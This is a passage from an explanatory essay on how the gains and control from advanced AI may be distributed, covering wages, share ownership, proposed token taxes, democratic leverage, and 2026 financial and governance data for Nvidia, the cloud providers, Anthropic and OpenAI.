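Workers would keep their leverage if production still required something only they could do. Suppose a product takes an hour of human work at $50 and $50 of machine work. If AI cuts the machine cost to $1, labour's share of the total cost rises from 50% to 98%. Trammell and Patel accept that the labour share could rise while people remain a bottleneck, but they doubt that this would last, because automating the remaining work would be so valuable.

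Customers may also insist on dealing with a human. Drago and Laine acknowledge that most parents would still want human teachers for their children, but argue that governments would no longer have a reason to pay for the schools. This assumes that governments fund schools only to get productive workers. Kuwait provides free education to citizens whose work contributes little to its revenue.

A more convincing reply is that scarce skills protect only those who have them. Britain's mule spinners stayed well paid for decades, while power looms ruined the handloom weavers. If AI companies needed a few thousand people with rare skills, those people could become very rich without anyone else gaining leverage.

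The outcome for everyone else depends on whether automation stops before it reaches every task. In another of Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines quickly take over most tasks but never the last group, and wages fall sharply before they recover. How long the recovery took would matter a great deal; British workers waited decades for their wages to rise.

### Competition and open-weight models

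If several companies sell AI of similar quality, none of them can charge much more than it costs to run, and most of the gain goes to customers. Open-weight models push prices down further because any firm with enough chips can offer them. Buyers of cheap cloth may have gained in the same way during the Industrial Revolution.

But cheaper AI does not make land or electricity less scarce, so their owners could collect the rent instead. A free model is also of limited use to someone who can't afford to run it, as grazing rights were to a family without a cow. Hadshar expects rich people to benefit most because they can buy more computing power. She also thinks the best developers will stay well ahead of the rest, possibly very far ahead if AI speeds up its own development.

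Competition can even weaken people's position. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms that keep human workers and human oversight are at a disadvantage when their rivals do without them. The same productivity gains that benefit people as customers may eliminate their jobs.

Critics of concentration want AI to spread. Drago and Laine call for systems that answer to individual users, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centres across democratic countries and keeping the best models available to many parties. Competition is a good safeguard against one company controlling everything, but it does much less to stop income from moving from workers to owners as a group.

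### Living on shares instead of wages

People who lose their wages could still live on what they own. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters think AI may take over most jobs but expect people to remain in the economy at least as consumers and owners of capital. Millions of workers already own shares through their pension funds.

Trammell and Patel show how unequal Americans' wealth would be at the start. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022, even indirectly. The Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. South Africa's income Gini, one of the highest on record, was 0.63 in 2014.

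People don't all hold the same mix of assets. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which contribute nothing to the production of chips or robots. Share ownership is highly concentrated, with a Gini coefficient above 0.9. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are private, so most people can't invest in them directly. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

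Small shareholdings might still be enough to live on if returns became very high, as Trammell and Patel think they would. Shares worth $50,000 bring in $2,500 a year at 5% and $25,000 at 50%. But high returns would not help people who own no shares, and selling shares would be dangerous because someone who spent their capital could no longer earn it back by working.

People in poor countries would be in an even weaker position. Their economies have been able to catch up because imported machines made their underused workers more productive. That advantage would disappear if machines could run without workers. Few of these people own shares in AI companies, and they can't vote in the countries best able to tax those companies.

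### Taxing AI while voters still can

Voters could take a share of the proceeds from AI. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier in some ways, as long as democracy lasts. Governments now avoid very high taxes partly because they want people to work hard and start businesses. That reason would no longer apply if machines did both.

Raising taxes is difficult in practice because owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. At a return of 5%, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. At a return of 100%, this takes a year at most. Countries would therefore need to coordinate, and any country that stayed out could grow very fast.

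Irwin and colleagues propose a tax that is harder to escape, a "token tax" charged on the use of AI models. The provider pays it where the customer is rather than where the data centre is. At a rate of 10%, the government would get 10 cents on a customer's $1 bill. Countries without AI companies of their own would also receive revenue, and small providers would be exempt.

An AI company might under-report its tokens, so the cloud company that runs the model would first try to verify the count from outside. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount for that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway's oil tax. As a last resort, auditors would get access to the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody has solved the technical problems of the first two methods, which leaves only the most intrusive one. To catch firms that run models on their own machines, they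 suggest an international register of advanced chips.

The design has other weaknesses. It exempts AI that one business sells to another, so that the tax doesn't discourage investment. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would then pay no token tax on that work, although Irwin and colleagues also present such taxes as a way to remove the incentive to replace workers. They claim that revenue would hold steady when models become more efficient, unlike revenue from a tax on computation. But the tax is a percentage of the price, so if the bill for the same tokens drops from $1 to 50 cents, the tax drops from 10 cents to 5.

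Foreign governments might also retaliate. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies. Irwin and colleagues hope that a group of countries such as the European Union could resist such pressure.

Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax before they lose interest in their citizens' welfare. But to avoid slowing innovation, they suggest that it take effect only once AI is producing very large profits. A parliament could pass such a law now, but a future parliament could repeal it just as the money started to arrive. A constitutional rule, like the one that protects the capital of Alaska's oil fund, would be harder to undo.

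These arguments depend partly on whether people would keep the vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich extend it because they fear a revolution. If AI permanently removed that threat, only law and habit would sustain elections. Trammell and Patel reply that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and that AI might give many people access to dangerous weapons. They hope societies could find a way to keep real power widely shared, much as people who no longer do physical work stay fit by going to the gym, but they don't say what that would involve. A society that relied on its citizens' ability to do great damage would be frightening, and if Drago and Laine are right about surveillance and drones, the threat might not work anyway.

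### Whether the harm would last

Even if control became very concentrated, people would not necessarily have lost it for good. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing over decisions to AI is not the same as permanent disempowerment. People may still be able to overrule the system, replace it, or change the institutions that use it. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why each of these options would stop working, and evidence for the early steps of a scenario doesn't show that the last step will happen.

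Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition could deter countries from going back to human officials and managers, because any country that did so would fall behind those that didn't. They and Hadshar also think something important would be lost even if everyone lived comfortably. In Hadshar's view, a generous welfare state run by a few people would be much worse than one where everybody had a real say. This is a value judgement, not a prediction that people will be poor.

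Drago and Laine cite Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler* to argue that politics is unlikely to reduce inequality once AI has increased it. The four forces that Scheidel credits with reducing inequality in the past might not help much either. Plague and mass warfare reduced it partly because elites needed workers and soldiers, whom AI could replace, and a revolution might fail against an automated army. Only the collapse of the state would reduce inequality much as it did before.

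This makes lasting concentration more plausible, but only if Scheidel is right that peaceful politics does so little to reduce inequality. Sweden may be a counterexample, though wealth became more equal there when employers needed workers.

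## Who controls the gains from AI so far

AI does not yet do most paid work, so nobody can observe the society that these arguments describe. But companies that sell AI and the chips it runs on report their financial results, which show who receives the money so far. The rules attached to their shares show who makes the decisions, and the people who decide are often not the people who receive the money.

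### Chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, which buy chips mainly from Nvidia. The table shows results for the third quarter of 2026 (for Nvidia, the three months to 25 October).

| Company | Revenue | Profit or loss | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | Net profit of $65.3 billion | Published results, unaudited |
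| Amazon's cloud business | $46.0 billion | Operating profit of $17.8 billion | Published results, unaudited |
| Google's cloud business | $30.7 billion | Operating profit of $11.1 billion | Published results, unaudited |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | Operating loss of $0.6 billion | Share prospectus, unaudited for this quarter |
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | Operating loss of $10.9 billion | Investor documents seen by a newspaper |

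American rules require a full audit of a listed company's annual accounts but only a limited review of its quarterly ones. The OpenAI figures are less certain still, because the company isn't listed and publishes no accounts. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that the figures come from documents The Wall Street Journal saw.

Nvidia is the clearest winner. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), 93% of its revenue came from data centres, and it kept about $75 of every $100 in sales after the direct cost of its products. Much of that margin is probably economic rent, because customers have few good alternatives. The company had about 36,000 employees in early 2025, and even if it has 50,000 now, it made a profit of $1.3 million per employee in three months. It paid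 shareholders $28.1 billion in the same quarter through dividends and share buybacks, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

The cloud companies are spending their money on data centres instead. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta spent $207 billion on capital investment in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The total for 2026 could reach $740 billion. Not all of it is for AI, and the companies do not consistently report the AI share separately, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026).

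In the first nine months of 2026, these investments used $497 billion of the $498 billion in cash that the four companies' businesses generated, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares in that time, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks a year earlier.

The timing of when sales and costs are recorded makes the chip maker look better and the cloud company's costs look smaller. If a cloud company pays $10 billion for chips it expects to use for five years, the chip maker records the whole sale at once, while the cloud company records a cost of $2 billion a year. The investment bank Jefferies makes a similar point in Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill* (2026). The cloud businesses' current profits therefore don't yet include most of the cost of what they are building. Whether the investment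 is profitable depends on how much customers will pay for computing over the next few years.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, but it made an operating loss of $8.1 billion that year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile* (2026). Annual figures like these require a full audit. The loss includes the $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, equal to about a third of 2025 revenue.

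In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. Its operating loss fell to $0.7 billion. By its own adjusted measure, which leaves out some costs, it made a profit of $1.6 billion. Its net loss of $80.7 billion is a poor guide to how the business is doing, because most of it came from loans that investors can convert into shares. When the company becomes more valuable, the amount it owes these investors rises, and accountants record the increase as a loss.

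A company can gain control of something valuable without making a profit. A farmer who spends his whole harvest on clearing new land ends the year with no grain but a bigger farm. AI developers similarly spend much of their revenue on training new models, though a model is a less durable asset than land because a rival may overtake it within months.

Adding up the revenues in the table would also count some money more than once. Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic $100, Anthropic spends $55 of it on computing, and the cloud company spends $30 of that on chips. Anthropic, the cloud company and the chipmaker report $185 of revenue in total, although the law firm paid only $100. Some money also flows back to Anthropic. Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that bought $26 billion of its shares in November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching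 $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Figures from unnamed sources can be far off. Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $50 billion, about $20 billion less than the figure investors had heard a month earlier. The lower figure is much more consistent with quarterly revenue of $10 billion.

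### Owning shares without controlling the company

Anthropic had to disclose who controls it when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven founders own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). But a company they set up holds a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders decide by majority how to use that share, so four of them can outvote all the other shareholders combined on these matters.

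But they can't choose most of the board, because a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Neither the trust's share nor the founders' special share carries any right to profits, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but the directors it elects could.

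Anthropic presents this arrangement as a way to protect its mission from investors who care only about profit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the founders have also pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity. That would greatly reduce the money they keep, but it would not give anyone outside the company influence over its decisions. The law requires the board to weigh investors' interests against those of other people the company affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so someone who lost a job to AI could not.

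Amazon and Google each hold Anthropic stakes worth more than $100 billion, but the class of shares intended for strategic partners has no general voting rights. Suppliers can also have influence through their contracts. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $70 billion is due within a year, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. If revenue stopped growing, the companies that own the data centres would be in a strong position to set terms.

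Founders have similar power elsewhere. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together at Alphabet, held most of the votes through special shares. Nvidia has no such shares. In November 2026 its board accepted the resignation of its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, and ruled out his return. In late 2025 a non-profit nominally controlled OpenAI, and Microsoft owned 27% of the company, according to Futurism's *The Amount of Money OpenAI Lost Last Quarter Will Make You Choke* (2025).

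Control over the leading AI companies is therefore more concentrated than the right to their profits. Thousands of employees hold shares, and many people own small amounts through pension and index funds. The analysis firm Intropic expects that by the end of 2026, index funds will have bought up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered. These savers will receive part of any profit, but they have no say in how the companies are run, just as Estonian peasants had no say in the landlords' assembly.

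### Cheaper models and free users

Some of the gains from AI go to users through lower prices. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the price per token for a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50.

The price of completing a task falls more slowly than the price per token, partly because newer models often write far more text before they answer. If each token costs a tenth as much but a model uses five times as many, the task costs half as much. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the cost of achieving a given test result fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, which is still a much faster decline than buyers ever saw in the grain trade.

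Amazon's results may show the same trend. According to 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, large customers spent almost seven times as much on Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, as a year earlier, but the service processed nearly 17 times as many tokens. The comparison is rough because the two figures may not cover the same customers.

The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models to win customers from rivals and told investors that more cuts were possible. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A developer with the leading model therefore has little time to charge a high price for it before customers can get something similar elsewhere. But a four-month lead might be worth much more if the best models speed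 up research or are much better at finding security weaknesses in other people's computers.

About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). More than a billion others use it for free, though some of them now see advertisements.

Economists can estimate what people gain from an AI service by asking how much they would have to be paid to give it up. In a study published in 2025, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson found that American users of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) wanted $98 on average to go without it for a month. Across 82 million adult users, that comes to about $97 billion a year, many times what companies earned from such services in the United States in 2024.

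This estimate has weaknesses. People usually ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and a user who could switch to a similar service would lose less than the figure suggests. Users who gain in this way still do not control a surplus. A student who gets free help with an essay is better off, but she cannot invest that benefit, leave it to her children or use it to influence an election. The company can also take the benefit away by raising the price.

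### The labour share and young workers

American workers received 53.0% of output as pay in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to official data reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The share has averaged about 55.6% so far this decade. Over the previous year, output per hour rose by 2.1% and hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation.

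The small changes from one quarter to the next are unreliable. Early reports put the second-quarter share at 52.9% and then 52.8%, both below 53.0%, so statisticians must have raised the figure later.

AI is only one possible cause of the decline, and probably not the main one so far. Workers' share of GDP has been falling for decades as unions weakened and manufacturing moved to countries with lower wages, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026). Many firms also do not use AI yet. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The survey counts all firms equally, whatever their size, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI could be considerably higher.

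The job market was weak in 2026 but had not collapsed. Employers created 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2 million in 2024, and only 29,000 in September 2026, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026). Unemployment was 4.2%. Lower immigration may explain part of the slowdown, since the number of foreign-born workers has fallen by more than a million since January 2025. Layoffs hardly changed in September, and more people quit, which workers tend to do when they expect to find another job.

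The evidence of an effect on young people is better. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records for millions of American workers to compare occupations that are more exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones, such as nursing. They also compared people within the same company, so that a struggling firm hiring fewer people of every kind would not distort the result. In their August 2026 update, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers.

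The study has to rule out other reasons why jobs exposed to AI might have disappeared for young people. Technology companies hired unusually many people during the pandemic and then stopped, interest rates rose in 2022, and a tax change made software development more expensive in the United States. Comparing workers within the same company accounts for some of these effects, but not for a change that made every company want fewer junior programmers. The update's title begins with "No Widespread Displacement", so it does not claim that AI has reduced employment overall.

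If AI is the cause, its effect on bargaining power would extend beyond the lost jobs. A young programmer who can't easily find another position is in a weaker position to ask for a rise, and she lacks the experience that makes older colleagues hard to replace. But if employers train too few programmers now and still need experienced ones in ten years, those who did get a job could become very well paid.

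Workers can also lose their jobs because their employer needs money for chips. Finance.ua reports that Microsoft tried to save money by offering voluntary redundancy to about 60,000 employees in the same quarter that it spent $45 billion on capital investment. Such job losses would appear as an effect of AI even if AI had not taken over any of the work.

### Voters, governments and staff

People who dislike what AI companies are doing can still vote against politicians who support those companies. Democrats, many of them sceptical of data centres, made large gains in the American congressional elections of November 2026, and Khaleej Times writes that AI "arguably helped" them win. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) mentions investors' worries that the new Congress might crack down on AI companies. Data centres need land, electricity and building permits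 in places where people vote, so local opponents can withhold something the companies need.

It is too early to tell whether this will change the law. The most prominent federal measure of 2026 was voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, outside auditors and a special committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported. Some states have gone further. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers of the most advanced models to register with the state. These measures deal mainly with safety. They may help outsiders see what the companies are doing, but they leave ownership and profits as they are.

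The AI companies' staff have more bargaining power than most workers because they are hard to replace. In July 2026, staff wrote a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to slow the release of new capabilities. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* notes that his company released a new model, Opus 5.5, soon afterwards. We would expect this if each company fears losing customers to the others, even if its leaders sincerely want to slow down.

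Large customers also have some influence. Almost a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from two of them, and many had no long-term contract, so they were free to leave. They can demand lower prices, but they have no obvious reason to demand that the company share its profits with the public.

Few governments have taken a direct share in the gains. The United States acquired about 10% of the chip maker Intel in 2025, but agreed not to take a board seat. Norway's oil fund owns shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, so Norwegians already benefit when these companies do well. Both governments own ordinary minority stakes, and neither arrangement gives residents a yearly payment like Alaska's. More ambitious schemes have not been put into practice. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating AI as a commons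 in an economy that no longer aims for growth.

Experts on AI take the danger of concentrated power seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 of them in late 2025. They answered anonymously in three rounds, and could read each other's reasons and change their estimates between rounds. On average, those who rated "power centralization" gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before, and an 11% chance with practical, affordable countermeasures. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from 24 risks, 23.5% included power centralization, and only weapons and cyberattacks came up more often.

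These percentages are easy to misread. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, the worldwide collapse of democracy or $100 billion of financial losses, which would be far less terrible than the other two. The survey's definition also combines the concentration of power with an unfair distribution of benefits, so an expert who expected high inequality under a working democracy could give the same answer as one who expected a dictatorship with generous payments. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as a summary of experts' beliefs, not as measured frequencies.

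### Which of the four questions the data can answer

**Can anyone measure, store and seize the product?** The companies can measure it, but outsiders know much less, as the confusion over OpenAI's revenue shows. Published accounts help, but a tax official would still have to separate the surplus AI creates from the companies' other business. Nobody can store tokens as the temples stored barley, but profits can go into shares, land or more data centres.

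**Does an asset that someone can own limit production?** Advanced chips seem to be the scarcest asset at present, since Nvidia makes far larger profits than the companies that develop models. This could change quickly. Google has begun to sell its own AI chips to other companies, and Nvidia expects to keep only $71 to $72 of every $100 in sales next quarter. Current accounts can't show who will have the advantage when AI can do much more.

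**Can producers leave, refuse or revolt?** Workers can still change jobs, customers can choose another model and voters can replace their government. The data do not show how useful these options would be if AI could do most jobs, because nobody has had to rely on them in that situation. Evidence could come from a strike by office workers whose employer could immediately switch to AI, or from a government's attempt to tax AI companies heavily despite their opposition.

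**Do those in control need the producers as workers, taxpayers or soldiers?** They still do. More than half of American output goes to workers, and governments in rich countries depend heavily on taxes on wages and consumer spending. Owners can gain at the expense of workers they still need, as British mill owners did during Engels' pause, so a falling labour share does not show that this need is disappearing. Stronger evidence would be companies that kept growing for years while cutting staff of every age.
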